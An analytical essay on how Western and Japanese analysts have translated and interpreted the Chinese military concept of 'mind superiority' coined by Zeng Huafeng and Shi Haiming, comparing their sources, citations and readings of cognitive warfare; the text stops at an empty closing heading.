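# How English-language analysts have read Shi Haiming and Zeng Huafeng on "mind superiority"

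## What is "mind superiority", and why does it have several English names?

Mind superiority (制脑权, *zhinaoquan*) is a term from Chinese military writing. It means having the upper hand over an opponent's thinking and decisions, much as air superiority means having the upper hand in the sky. Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming brought the term to wide notice in 2014 with a book of that name. Both were scholars at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). English-language writers have since translated the term in at least four ways, some of which make readers think of propaganda and others of electrodes.

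### The authors and the book

According to Takahiro Tsuchiya's *Neuro Security* (2015), a Japanese article with an English abstract, Zeng was then a professor and dean of NUDT's school of humanities and social sciences, and Shi was a lecturer at an NUDT research centre on defence technology and social development. The term therefore did not come from a brain laboratory, which matters when reading translations that use the word "brain".

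The American analyst Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, traces Shi and Zeng's thinking through three publications. In July 2011 they published an article on visual images, cognition and war in a university journal in Changsha, with Shi as first author. In May 2013 they published another, on "national cognitive space security" (国家认知空间安全), in a journal of PLA political work. Roughly, the term means that a country must defend its people's beliefs and opinions as it defends its territory. Their book followed in 2014, with a subtitle that Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates as *The Rules of War and National Security Strategy in the Global Media Age*. It describes a book about media and does not mention artificial intelligence.

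Zeng and Shi also promoted the idea in the press. Tsuchiya lists two essays under both their names, from December 31, 2013 and February 2014, in the *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, which also prints pieces by individual officers and scholars. In March 2014 the two gave an interview to the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Tsuchiya's account of the concept draws largely on it. Tsuchiya found an earlier use of the word in the title of a 2000 book by Zheng Youlin, who meant by it a controlling advantage in financial markets.

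Analysts even disagree about who published the book. Beauchamp-Mustafaga names the Academy of Military Science Press. Elsa Kania, another American analyst, names People's Liberation Army (PLA) Press in *Minds at War* (2020), and Tsuchiya's bibliography lists the same publisher. PLA Press looks likelier because Tsuchiya worked from the book as well as the interview, and wrote four years before either American, but only a title page or a library catalogue would settle it.

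The publisher matters because the Academy of Military Science is the PLA body that has traditionally dealt with strategy and doctrine (the officially adopted principles that guide how a military plans and fights), so its imprint makes a book sound closer to official thinking. A brief from IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, names the academy itself as the book's publisher and describes the contents, a proposal by two professors, as the PLA's strategy for cognitive warfare.

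### What the concept covers

In Tsuchiya's account of the March 2014 interview, Zeng and Shi begin by criticizing ordinary war, which they call "physical war" because its weapons are based on physics. They had written a book in 2007 about moving from physical to psychological war. They argue that physical war has become ruinously expensive. By their figures, killing one enemy soldier cost 3,000 dollars in Napoleon's day and 6 million in the Gulf War of 1991. Nuclear weapons added the danger that a country destroys itself along with its enemy.

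Zeng and Shi then look at how the United States fought its recent wars. During the Gulf War, the American military held more than seventy press conferences and released footage of guided bombs hitting buildings. It opened the later Iraq war with about 300 cruise missiles, which they read as an attack on the Iraqis' will to resist as well as on their forces.

On this basis, they describe war in three kinds of space: natural space (land, sea, air and outer space), technological space (the internet) and cognitive space (people's minds and feelings). Whoever wins mind superiority in cognitive space may not need to send troops into battle. Zeng and Shi consider this the highest form of war in the information age and present it as the modern version of the old Chinese ideal of winning without fighting.

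Cognitive space is an awkward battlefield. It has no visible border, so a government can tell when a foreign aircraft enters its airspace but has no comparable way to detect foreign ideas. The media can also steer what circulates there. Zeng and Shi give the example of Hollywood war films, from which audiences abroad absorb an image of American invincibility without noticing. The contest also has no end date. They point to Western cultural exchanges with the Soviet bloc, which they regard as a campaign of subversion that ran for decades.

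Both American analysts quote a later, tidier definition of cognitive space, from an October 2017 *PLA Daily* article by Zhu Xueling and Zeng. In Beauchamp-Mustafaga's translation, Zhu and Zeng define it as "the area in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist", and where people reach decisions by reasoning. They include leadership, morale, cohesion, training, experience, awareness of the situation and public opinion. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits the article to Zeng alone in the main text but lists Zhu first in the endnote. Shi was not an author, so it is a mistake to quote the definition as Shi's.

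The definition is partly American in origin. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the idea of a cognitive domain, alongside the physical and information domains, to a 2001 US Department of Defense report to Congress. *共軍的認知領域作戰* (2020), the Chinese version of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article printed by Taiwan's defence ministry, reproduces a diagram from that report with labels including leadership, unit cohesion, morale, experience and training. The overlap with Zhu and Zeng's list is unlikely to be a coincidence.

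### Four ways to win it

In a June 2014 interview with the *PLA Daily*, Zeng named four tactics for winning mind superiority: manipulating perception, cutting off historical memory, changing ways of thinking and deconstructing symbols. Shi took no part in that interview either. But Tsuchiya found nearly the same list in the March interview and attributes it to both scholars, so it is safer to credit the pair with the four tactics than with the 2017 definition. The March interview also gives examples.

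Manipulating perception means shaping what people believe is happening so that they act as the manipulator wishes. Zeng and Shi borrow a list of tools from the American futurist Alvin Toffler, including accusing the enemy of atrocities, exaggerating what is at stake, and dismissing whatever the other side says as propaganda. Their example is Ukraine in early 2014, where they claim Western governments used the internet, the press and friendly politicians to steer the protests until Ukraine's government fell. Their account of the crisis is very one-sided, but it makes clear what they mean by the tactic.

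Cutting off historical memory is meant to make people open to other values by separating them from their country's past. The example given is Chinese television dramas about the war against Japan. They give the resistance fighters almost superhuman powers because that entertains viewers and makes money, and audiences forget how terrible the war was. It's an odd illustration of a tactic of war, since Chinese television producers are responsible and no enemy is involved.

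To change how a society thinks, an attacker influences its elites, who then persuade everyone else. Zeng and Shi say that the West did this to the Soviet Union in the last years of the Cold War by influencing Soviet economists. In their account, the economists filled the press with arguments for a market economy, the public gave up on its own system, and the state collapsed, though historians would cite many other causes.

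Finally, symbols are things like national dress, anniversaries, monuments and heroes that hold a society together. Zeng and Shi argue that if these are mocked for long enough, people lose their sense of who they are. They cite the Chinese-style suit that Xi Jinping wore on a visit to France as one such symbol, and they welcome China's decision to set up a memorial day for the Nanjing massacre as a way of keeping its memory alive.

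All four tactics are slow forms of persuasion, and none requires a device that acts directly on the brain. Most of the examples are about defence, with China or another rival of the West as the victim. Tsuchiya remarks that the concept blames Western, and above all American, ideas for China's own problems, and adds that China could equally use the same methods against others.

Mind superiority also has a technological side, which supports translations of *zhinaoquan* that mention the brain. In the March interview, Zeng and Shi describe the film *Avatar*, whose hero controls a distant body through a link to his brain, as a glimpse of future war. They say that the American military is working on such links and that China must pay close attention. Tsuchiya thinks they drew a good deal from *Mind Wars*, a book by the American ethicist Jonathan Moreno on brain science and the military, which they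 had cited in 2012. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports that their own book treats subliminal messages, which influence people without their awareness, as a key technology.

### One word, four translations

制脑权 combines 制 (*zhi*, to control), 脑 (*nao*, the brain) and 权 (*quan*, power or right). Chinese officers already used other terms with this pattern, such as 制海权 for control of the sea and 制空权 for control of the air. According to an April 2020 essay in PLA Daily, control of sea, air and land decided wars in the age of machines, and control of information, cognition and intelligence will decide them in the age of information.

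English has no single equivalent for the frame 制…权. Naval writers speak of "command of the sea", while air forces speak of "air superiority". So each translator has to pick a noun, and the nouns differ in strength. In American air doctrine, for instance, "supremacy" means a greater degree of control than "superiority", a distinction absent from the Chinese frame.

The middle character, 脑, is harder to translate. It is the ordinary word for the brain, but Chinese speakers also use it loosely for the mind. The English word "brainwashing", for example, is a literal translation of 洗脑, which refers to changing what someone thinks. A translator of *zhinaoquan* must decide whether to render 脑 as "brain" or "mind".

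Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Kania each translated the term with a word for the mind, while Tsuchiya and Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, kept its reference to the brain. Takagi's article, *New Tech, New Concepts*, is mostly about other Chinese authors.

| Writer | English rendering | What it suggests to an English reader |
|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp-Mustafaga | mind superiority | Persuasion: propaganda and the shaping of opinion |
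| Kania | mental dominance | Better decisions: out-thinking the enemy |
| Takagi | control of the brain | Physical interference: making people obey |
| Tsuchiya | brain supremacy | Brain science as a new field of military rivalry |

In a long endnote on this choice of term, Kania allows "mind dominance", "mental superiority" and "cognitive superiority" as alternatives, and explains the concept as the superiority in reasoning and decision-making that an army needs to win on the battlefield. This reading isn't wrong, but it covers only half of the idea. Zeng and Shi also discuss television dramas and national monuments, which have little to do with a commander's judgement. Kania quotes only the part of their 2017 definition about decisions, leaving out feelings, beliefs and values.

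Tsuchiya uses the term "brain supremacy" in an article about neuroscience and security, whose abstract calls the brain, the mind and artificial intelligence a sixth strategic territory after land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The term suggests neuroscience, but Tsuchiya describes the concept as close to brainwashing, and as an extension to foreign countries of the political work that the PLA had long done at home. Tsuchiya finds the Americans well ahead on the science and the Chinese still at the stage of proposing a concept.

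The word "brain" can lead readers to infer more than a text supports. Chinascope's *PLA: Cognitive Warfare Has Entered the Era of Combat for Brain Control* is an English translation of a 2020 *PLA Daily* article. In their introduction, the translators treat the article as evidence that the PLA had already begun research on controlling human brains. The article describes cognitive warfare as acting directly on the brain, but speeches and newspapers also do that in a sense, so this description cannot show that a research programme exists.

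Specialists still divide along this line. Naganuma's (長沼) Japanese study *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, which draws on the *PLA Daily*, describes the PLA's cognitive operations as selecting and passing on information to sway judgement and win people over. Landoni's *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (2026) treats the PLA's cognitive and biological warfare together and opens with a photograph of a person in a brain-wave experiment. Of the English names, "mind superiority" best fits the four tactics of 2014, but it hides the Chinese term's resemblance to the terms for control of the sea and air. The Taiwanese translators of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article restored the term as 制腦權 in one sentence, but in the next they rendered "mind superiority" as 心理優勢, an ordinary phrase for psychological advantage.

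### Words that look alike

The Chinese term for intelligence dominance (制智权, *zhizhiquan*) differs from the term for mind superiority by one character, with 智 (intelligence) in place of 脑. A February 2020 essay in PLA Daily ties intelligence dominance to advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, which help a force observe, decide and act. A side could have all of these advantages without changing any enemy's mind. He Fuchu, a general and vice president of the Academy of Military Science, likewise named the two as separate requirements for success in future war, along with "biological dominance".

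Even so, Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Chinese writers have used intelligence dominance as another name for mind superiority, and Kania calls the terms "interrelated or sometimes synonymous". Both cite the same *PLA Daily* article of March 2018, by Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Takagi's article, which is in Japanese and English, describes "intelligence dominance" and "control of the brain" as becoming new areas of struggle. The Japanese joins the terms with a particle that lists separate items, but the English uses "or", which a reader could take to mean that they are two names for one thing.

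The phrase "brain control" is more confusing, because it can mean opposite things. In Chinese, 脑控 (*naokong*) is control by the brain, where a person steers a machine with brain signals. Science and Technology Daily (2016), a Chinese newspaper, gives examples including a Japanese bicycle, a German car and an American race between drones flown by thought. Reversing the characters gives 控脑 (*kongnao*), control of the brain, where the person is the target. Kania distinguishes the two terms in Chinese, but in English uses "brain control" for steering machines and also quotes He Fuchu on future "brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with people's consciousness. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also offers "brain control" as another translation of *zhinaoquan*, explaining that the PLA uses it for linking humans to machines. That explanation fits 脑控 but not the four tactics.

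Some of the confusion began in Chinese, though. In October 2016, within three years of the book, the *PLA Daily* used Zeng and Shi's term for a contest in brain science. The article was about national brain research programmes, and its headline, as Kania cites it, called mind superiority the new high ground of military competition. A translator who met the term there would have had good reason to write "brain". The same article is Kania's source for the difference between 脑控 and 控脑.

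## What did Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Elsa Kania take from the work?

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Kania cited the 2014 book within about four months of each other, for very different purposes. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used it in a history of Chinese psychological warfare. Kania, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed it alongside brain-computer interfaces, artificial intelligence and gene editing.

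Neither analyst quotes a passage from the book. Their quotations from Zeng come from shorter pieces, mostly in the *PLA Daily*. The two readings are not fully independent, since Kania recommends Beauchamp-Mustafaga's article in her endnote on the book, and in his endnote on the term, Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites her earlier work on joining humans and machines.

### Mind superiority as the goal of influence operations

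"Cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战) is a PLA term for operations meant to influence how an opponent's leaders, troops or public think and decide. In a September 2019 article in the newsletter *China Brief*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes them as the next stage of psychological warfare, with mind superiority as their goal.

The link between the two terms is largely Beauchamp-Mustafaga's own. The endnote to that sentence is about translation and cites nothing by Zeng or Shi. The link is reasonable, because Zeng and Shi wrote about winning mind superiority in "cognitive space", and Chinese authors also use "cognitive space operations" for the same activity. But quoting it as a formula from the book would be misleading.

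Beauchamp-Mustafaga then divides the PLA's research into three phases. In the first, around 2005, Chinese authors were studying American ideas about network-centric warfare, in which computer networks give scattered units a shared picture of the battle. They wanted to know how commanders perceive and decide in wartime, and they did not see the internet as the main means of influence. His example is a December 2005 article by Zhao Liang and Luo Xueshan on modeling collaboration in such a war. Many of these early writings seem to draw on a single Chinese book about American operations.

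In the second phase, from 2013 to 2016, party leaders believed that Washington was using social media to bring down governments it disliked, and they feared that China's could be next. Chinese officers had noticed social media's role in Iran's 2009 protests, and the Arab Spring followed. A 2015 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University described unnamed countries using Twitter and Facebook as the "engine" of "color revolutions", a name for popular uprisings that the party blames on foreign plots. That same year Li Donghang wrote in the *PLA Daily* that China was already in a war for mind superiority, and Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang applied the term to color revolutions.

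Zeng and Shi represent this phase because their 2013 article on "national cognitive space security" was about protecting a country's own people, and the book came a year later. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits them as the first in the PLA to show a wide audience that the internet could sway a whole nation's opinion. The qualifier "wide audience" matters because Lu Jixuan had published a book on cognitive domain operations in 2012, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not obtain.

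The defensive reading fits the March 2014 interview that Tsuchiya summarizes. The emphasis on the internet fits the interview less well, because Zeng and Shi said at least as much in it about films and television.

The third phase is the turn to attack. Beauchamp-Mustafaga doesn't date it but says it soon followed, as PLA authors began to write about influencing enemy populations in peacetime. The earliest example is a December 2016 article in *China Military Science* by Shi Zhongwu (not Shi Haiming).

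Some evidence in the same article doesn't fit this order. In December 2011, before the fearful phase began, Bu Jiang and colleagues proposed imitating the voices of enemy leaders and commanders to trick the other side into bad decisions. They also listed peacetime uses for fake video. Beauchamp-Mustafaga counts this as part of a line of research at NUDT, where Zeng and Shi worked. Since some PLA authors were planning deception all along, the phases are better read as changes in what PLA authors worried about most.

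Zeng's work doesn't fit entirely within the second phase either. In the October 2017 article, Zhu Xueling and Zeng write of using "information and popular spiritual and cultural products as weapons" to change the values and even the social systems of other countries. Their model is what the United States did to the Soviet Union, so the quoted words could equally be describing an American method or recommending that China attack in the same way.

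### Who wrote the evidence on attack

Most of the case for a turn to offense draws on writers other than Zeng and Shi. Its theoretical part comes from a 2018 framework by Luo Yuyan and five colleagues at NUDT. Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates the framework to August in his text and to April in his endnote. August is probably right, because Kania cites the journal's fourth issue of that year, and in other years the second and third issues came out in April and June.

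Luo and colleagues list six technologies. Three affect a person's ability to think:

- measuring an adversary's psychological state;
- interfering with it, for instance by using microwaves to cause confusion or hallucinations;
- strengthening the thinking of one's own side.

The other three concern preparing subliminal messages, planting them and detecting the enemy's. So the framework covers defense as well as attack, and its authors call the cognitive domain a main battlefield for "other countries conducting ideological penetration".

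Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees signs that China had already deployed some of these weapons, and this is the weakest part of the article. One sign is the American complaint that Chinese lasers had dazzled pilots near Djibouti, which is an attack on eyesight. Another is the unexplained illness of American diplomats in Guangzhou in 2018, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges that nobody had blamed a particular country for it.

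It is still plausible that the book had some influence on the framework. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, both treat subliminal messaging as a key technology. The researchers behind them also seem to be connected. Zhu, Zeng's co-author in 2017, published a study of subliminal images of faces with Lei Xiao in 2013, and a researcher whose name has the same Chinese characters as Lei Xiao's co-wrote the framework. These links do not show that Luo and colleagues took their plan from Zeng and Shi.

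The practical evidence comes from Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, which was then part of the Strategic Support Force. In October 2018, Liu Huiyan and three other engineers there published an article on the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. They discussed Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan, and suggested buying or renting equipment from civilian companies to save money while keeping the work secret.

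Taiwan held local elections the following month, and its government accused China of interfering. Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers Base 311 the likely source of the disinformation and notes that the engineers had drafted their article in May, as the interference was increasing. Anonymous Taiwanese security officials also blamed the Strategic Support Force. Other researchers suspected the party's propaganda and United Front departments, or private contractors.

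The engineers' article is good evidence of what they wanted but poorer evidence of what they could do, because they complain that the PLA had "little research on the technology and equipment" for operations on mainstream social networks. A unit can spread false stories without special equipment, though. A less ambitious 2017 text by Lai Dongwei, a graduate student at a PLA political institute, may be closer to actual practice. It explained how to adjust mainland Mandarin so that posts on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, would sound local.

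Beauchamp-Mustafaga also cites three patents as proof of real-world use. Judging by their titles, they cover managing safety in complex space systems, simulating combat effectiveness, and assessing how easy equipment is to understand. None of these sounds like a tool for manipulating foreign social media, though the article treats them as support for that use.

### Mental dominance among brains and machines

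The US National Defense University's journal *PRISM* published Kania's *Minds at War* online on January 9, 2020. It starts with what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the form of war the PLA expects artificial intelligence to bring about. Chinese strategists expect battles to become so fast and complicated that human commanders will struggle to keep up. Kania describes the remedies they discuss, including linking brains to computers, stimulating the brain to sharpen attention, dividing decisions between people and machines, and perhaps one day altering genes.

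Kania translates the term as "mental dominance", which here means an advantage in thinking. A side can gain it by confusing the enemy or by making its own commanders think faster and better. The second method is a large addition to Zeng and Shi's account, since none of their four tactics improves the thinking of one's own side.

Kania's notes show who wrote the Chinese text behind each claim:

| Claim in *Minds at War* | Chinese text in the notes | Zeng or Shi? |
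|---|---|---|
| Mental dominance will matter in peace and war | Zeng and Shi's 2014 book | Both |
| The cognitive domain involves decisions reached by reasoning | Zhu and Zeng (2017); Luo and colleagues (2018) | Zeng |
| Subverting an enemy's thinking can win without fighting | Zhu and Zeng (2017) | Zeng |
| Cognitive conflict weakens will and manipulates decisions | Wang Zhaowen and Fu Minghua (2015); Shi and Zeng (2014 article) | Both |
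| The brain will become a new combat space | He Fuchu (2017) | Neither |
| Mental and intelligence dominance will be key points of struggle | Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning (2018) | Neither |
| Armies will imitate, enhance or control the brain | *PLA Daily* article on brain research (2016) | Neither |
| Genetic weapons allow a new kind of deterrence | Zeng and Shi (2018 or 2019) | Both |
| Genetic attack will have a profound impact on war | Li Fang and Shi (2016) | Shi |

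The claims about will, persuasion and winning without fighting do come from Zeng, sometimes with Shi. But Shi and Zeng's 2014 article is about a strategy for national cognitive space security, while Kania cites it for what an attacker tries to do. The citation may be accurate, since a text about defense may well describe attack, but readers don't learn from it that Shi and Zeng were writing about protection.

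The claims about brains as battlefields and about speed come from other writers. Kania attributes the idea that mental and intelligence dominance will be the main points of struggle to a "growing number" of PLA scholars and strategists, but her note cites only one article, by Shen and Zhang, which is thin support for a trend. Her note for He Fuchu's remark on "brain-control weaponry" reads only "Ibid.", which leads back through earlier notes to Shen and Zhang. The quotation more likely comes from He's own article of August 2017, which Kania cites elsewhere.

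Kania also reports that another group at Zeng and Shi's university, NUDT, has studied brain-machine interfaces for more than twenty years and can use brain signals to operate a robot or drive a vehicle. Hu Dewen led that work, and nothing in Kania's account connects Zeng and Shi with it.

Kania extends the term furthest when discussing biotechnology, suggesting that comparing human genomes with those of other primates might eventually help scientists increase human intelligence and so enable "mental dominance". No Chinese text about mind superiority supports this extension. Kania presents it as a possibility, and it is best read as Kania's own speculation about how several lines of research could combine.

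### One newspaper article, two subjects

Both analysts cite the *PLA Daily* of October 20, 2016, apparently for different articles. Beauchamp-Mustafaga credits his to Song Wen, Liang Ningning and Yang Kegong, and gives a headline about brain projects as a new height in world technology competition. Kania names no authors and gives a headline about mental dominance, citing a copy on the *People's Daily* website.

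The two articles are very probably the same one. A week later, Science and Technology Daily reprinted a piece by the same three authors and credited it to the *PLA Daily* of October 20. The reprint contains the line about mind superiority that appears in Kania's headline and the four kinds of military brain research that she lists. It also features Tong Li, a brain-computer interface researcher whose work Kania describes from this source. Chinese news sites often give reprinted articles new headlines, which would explain the difference.

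Song, Liang and Yang explain that national brain projects combine research on the brain with research on machines modeled on it, and they sort the military uses into four groups. 脑控 is steering machines by thought, and 控脑 is interfering with other people's thinking. "Imitating the brain" means building weapons, robots and information systems that can recognize, reason and judge. "Enhancing the brain" is done with electromagnetic waves, ultrasound or lasers, and their example is an American project to keep soldiers awake and alert. The reprint has one sentence on 控脑 and no example of it.

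Three of the four uses don't affect the enemy's mind. Yet the heading above them describes a struggle for mind superiority in "cognitive space". Those are Zeng and Shi's terms, though the reprint does not name them. In 2014, a country was said to win mind superiority by shaping what people believed. By late 2016, it seemed that a country could also win it through better neuroscience. The science was still modest, and the thought-controlled drone in the authors' American example had flown nine meters.

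Beauchamp-Mustafaga, whose argument is about propaganda, mentions this second meaning only in an endnote. Kania discusses it in the main text. After a passage on subversion and the party's fear of color revolutions, Kania begins the next paragraph with "Consequently" and turns to the importance of military brain science. But a government's fear of subversion through Facebook doesn't create a need for brain implants. Chinese writers had put the two subjects under one name, and Kania presents them as cause and effect.

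### Genetic attack: warning or proposal?

The main text of *Minds at War* names Zeng and Shi once each, both times in discussing genetic weapons. It mentions their writing on mind superiority only in the notes. The discussion of genetic weapons builds on *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (Kania and VornDick 2019), which looks at how China hopes to combine military, scientific and commercial work in biology.

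Kania attributes to Zeng the view that "biological deterrence" should count as a new kind of deterrence, including the potential for weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Kania's note cites an essay that Zeng wrote with Shi and dates it February 2019, but one of the note's two links points to a page from February 2018. Kania then quotes Shi on the "high lethality, low cost and diverse means of genetic attack", and on the profound effect this will have on future wars. The quotation comes from an October 2016 article by Shi and Li Fang on a Chinese news site.

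Kania calls such discussions troubling, but adds in note 119 that some of these writings are vague, probably on purpose, about whether their authors are warning that others could attack China in this way or proposing that China develop the weapons itself.

Some articles are warnings. In November 2017, for example, the *PLA Daily* ran one on gene weapons as a threat to human security. It begins with Vladimir Putin's statement that someone was collecting biological samples from Russians, and the US Air Force's reply that a medical unit had gathered samples, but not to make weapons. It then covers Germany's germ weapons in the First World War, Japan's Unit 731 and the Soviet arsenal. A subheading calls gene weapons a "biological atomic bomb" with enormous killing power.

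Li and Shi's sentence would fit in an article like that one. People call a weapon cheap and deadly both to promote it and to warn about it, so the quotation cannot show that Shi wanted China to have one. The essay on deterrence is harder to read as only a warning, since a country deters others with weapons it has or might plausibly have. But its title calls technological deterrence a "new trend" in the use of military power, and Zeng and Shi may have been describing what major powers do in general.

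Kania finds the phrase "specific ethnic genetic attacks" in the 2017 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook, and almost the same wording in a book by Zhang Shibo, a former head of that university. The repetition shows that the phrase was circulating among senior people, but it doesn't establish what Zeng and Shi meant. Neither passage concerns mind superiority.

### Where artificial intelligence comes in

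Neither analyst cites the 2014 book for anything about artificial intelligence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga first discusses the subject when he describes the Base 311 engineers, who wanted better natural language processing and deep learning to imitate voices, spread propaganda and measure the mood of internet users. He returns to it when he discusses a June 2019 article by Li Bicheng, Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao. By his account, they wanted the PLA to replace "sockpuppets", false accounts run by people, with software that would write posts and choose when to publish them.

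Kania cites the same 2019 article for the idea of using intelligent software agents to guide public opinion. This is where AI fits most naturally with the book, because the aim is still to change what people believe, with a machine doing some of the writing. Kania also says that deepfakes and social media have created new options for manipulation. This is a sensible observation about technology, but Kania cites no Chinese source for it, so it should not be read as a prediction by Zeng and Shi.

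Elsewhere in *Minds at War*, AI has little to do with persuasion. The passages that draw on Shen and Zhang describe it as helping commanders decide faster, and the article by Song, Liang and Yang describes it as a product of studying the brain. A reader who sees all three grouped under mental dominance could easily think the 2014 book was about military AI.

Shi did turn to that subject later, in a 2019 book with Jia Zhenzhen whose title translates as *Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare*. Kania cited it in the notes to a 2021 work on AI and Chinese military innovation, as one sign of the PLA's interest in intelligentized war. Those notes don't cite the book on mind superiority or anything else by Zeng.

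## How did Koichiro Takagi describe similar ideas from other Chinese authors?

Koichiro Takagi, the Japanese colonel who translates *zhinaoquan* as "control of the brain", writes about Chinese military thought for American readers. He said on the Information Professionals Association's podcast (*#121 Koichiro Takagi on East Asia Security*) that he studied artificial intelligence and data mining at Hokkaido University before joining the army in 2004. He later designed operational plans for Japan's Joint Staff.

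Takagi published *New Tech, New Concepts* on the American website War on the Rocks on April 13, 2022. He predicts a struggle for control of the brain in intelligentized warfare but does not mention Zeng or Shi. None of the 53 footnotes in a bilingual version of the article names either scholar.

Takagi does not footnote the sentence containing the term. Just before it, he says that the core of intelligentized warfare is direct control of the enemy's will, citing a 2021 Japanese translation of a book by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang. Most of the other researchers in his notes are Japanese or American.

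One of them, a 2020 study of intelligentized warfare, could in principle have passed on something from Shi and Zeng. Takagi credits it to "Yatsuka", whose name is actually Masaaki Yatsuzuka, of the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research institute of Japan's defense ministry. NIDS lists an English version from January 2022. But Takagi uses the study only to describe the main features of intelligentized warfare and to show how few theorists discussed it in the 2000s. One of those features is fighting in the cognitive domain, which Chinese authors were discussing long before the 2014 book. Naganuma cites a *PLA Daily* article on it from August 2003.

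Takagi's later work doesn't discuss Shi or Zeng either, so his writing is not a source for their views. The Chinese military figures he names in his other articles from 2022 and 2023 are Pang, Guo Yunfei, Qi Jianguo and Li Minghai. The main text of his 2025 review of the *PLA Daily* does not name the newspaper's writers.

### Pang's miniature machines

Takagi begins by arguing that China would find it hard to invade Taiwan, because the strait's currents and shallow seabed hamper submarines, anti-ship missiles threaten landing craft, and the PLA has never fought a modern war. Missile strikes meant to keep American forces away could instead draw them into a long war. A way to make Taiwan give in without conventional fighting would therefore appeal to Chinese leaders. This is a good argument that they would want such a method, but it doesn't show that they have one.

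Takagi uses an example from Pang's book to show what it might look like. A tiny unmanned machine, perhaps made to look like a small animal, slips into the room of a president, a member of Congress or a military commander. At a chosen moment it threatens the target or the target's family, perhaps with a weapon, a drug or "some yet-to-be-determined form of mind control", and presents the attacker's demands in text, speech or pictures.

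The public might want to fight back if it learned that a foreign country had threatened or killed its leaders. So the attacker also spreads false stories to discredit the government, perhaps with software that operates online. The aim is to get people to accept the frightened leader's change of policy.

Most of this scenario is blackmail. Only the drugs and the unspecified mind control act directly on anyone's brain, and the president's beliefs need not change as long as the president obeys. Zeng and Shi wanted to change beliefs. They were also interested in elites, but they wanted to persuade them, as with the Soviet economists in their example, rather than frighten them.

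The two methods also differ in what the victim knows. Zeng and Shi's example of Hollywood films depends on audiences not noticing the influence, whereas a threat works only if its target notices and understands it. Pang's false stories are closer to the 2014 tactic of manipulating perception, but they only support the threat, by keeping the public quiet after the leader has given way. Unlike Zeng and Shi's four tactics, Pang's machine needs artificial intelligence to navigate and time its actions.

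Takagi thinks China already has some of the data it would need to influence people. He lists stolen or collected records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, 383 million from a hotel company and more than 100,000 from the US Navy. These records could help an attacker decide whom to pressure and how. But Takagi also reports that China used similar data to identify CIA agents abroad, which would be reason enough to collect it.

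### How much can rest on one strategist?

Takagi says that Pang's methods are not an official Chinese plan. He also knows that foreign readers can badly misread a Chinese officer's book. In 1999, two air force colonels who were not strategy specialists published *Unrestricted Warfare* on their own initiative. China never adopted it as its strategy, but an English edition carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, and journalists and policymakers took it for official thinking.

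Takagi argues that Pang is different because Xi Jinping officially adopted a theory that Pang had been working on for nearly two decades. Pang proposed intelligentized warfare as early as 2004, when few others were discussing it, and the government took up the concept in its July 2019 defense white paper.

In the white paper, the government endorsed the broad idea that Pang had promoted, but not his account of how to frighten a president. The white paper says, in the translation that NIDS (2020) quotes, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". This is a forecast about the form of war, and Takagi notes that the government had not officially defined "intelligent warfare". Naganuma adds that the white paper contains nothing on cognitive warfare, which Takagi considers the most important part of the concept.

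Like Takagi, the NIDS researchers connected the two subjects. They expected intelligentized war to have targets in "cognitive spaces" as well as physical ones. China's official commitment to military AI has become firmer since 2019. In *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), Takagi points out that Xi used "intelligentization" three times at the party congress of October 2022. Five years earlier, Xi had spoken only of mechanization and making better use of information.

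But this evidence is inconclusive. Takagi says the PLA wants AI for four purposes: autonomous weapons, processing large amounts of information, faster decisions, and cognitive warfare. He says the first three have close American counterparts and only cognitive warfare is distinctively Chinese. A leader who calls for intelligentization could therefore have the first three in mind and care little about the fourth.

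On the podcast, recorded after his second article of 2022, Takagi also called *Unrestricted Warfare* one of the two roots of Chinese cognitive warfare, along with intelligentized warfare. He said that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, and senior officers had read the book and that it had greatly influenced them. In 2003 the PLA officially adopted the "three battles" of public opinion, psychology and law, which resemble methods in the book.

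Takagi's two accounts are compatible, since a private book can influence policy without being policy. But on the podcast he offered little evidence of influence beyond the order of events, which is weak support. In April 2022 he used the book to warn against taking an officer's writing too seriously, whereas on the podcast he used it as an example of such writing changing what the state did.

### Tank or bomber?

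Takagi leaves open whether Pang's ideas would work. He asks whether AI in intelligentized warfare will turn out like the tank in 1940 or like the strategic bomber.

France had many tanks in 1940, and they performed better than Germany's. But the French used them to support infantry, as in the First World War, while the Germans massed theirs in armored divisions and broke through the Ardennes forest. Takagi concludes that the idea behind a technology's use matters more than the technology's quality, and he fears that Western analysts may overlook a new idea because China's equipment still looks inferior.

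The bomber is a counterexample. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that air raids on an enemy's capital would terrify its citizens into demanding peace. Takagi writes that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. Japan's surrender after two atomic bombs makes this claim debatable, and in 2025 he said more cautiously that no country had surrendered "solely" because of strategic bombing.

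Takagi did not settle the question in April 2022, but Pang's scenario more closely resembles the bomber. Douhet and Pang both expected fear to achieve what an army otherwise would, and assumed that frightened people would give in.

### What Ukraine changed

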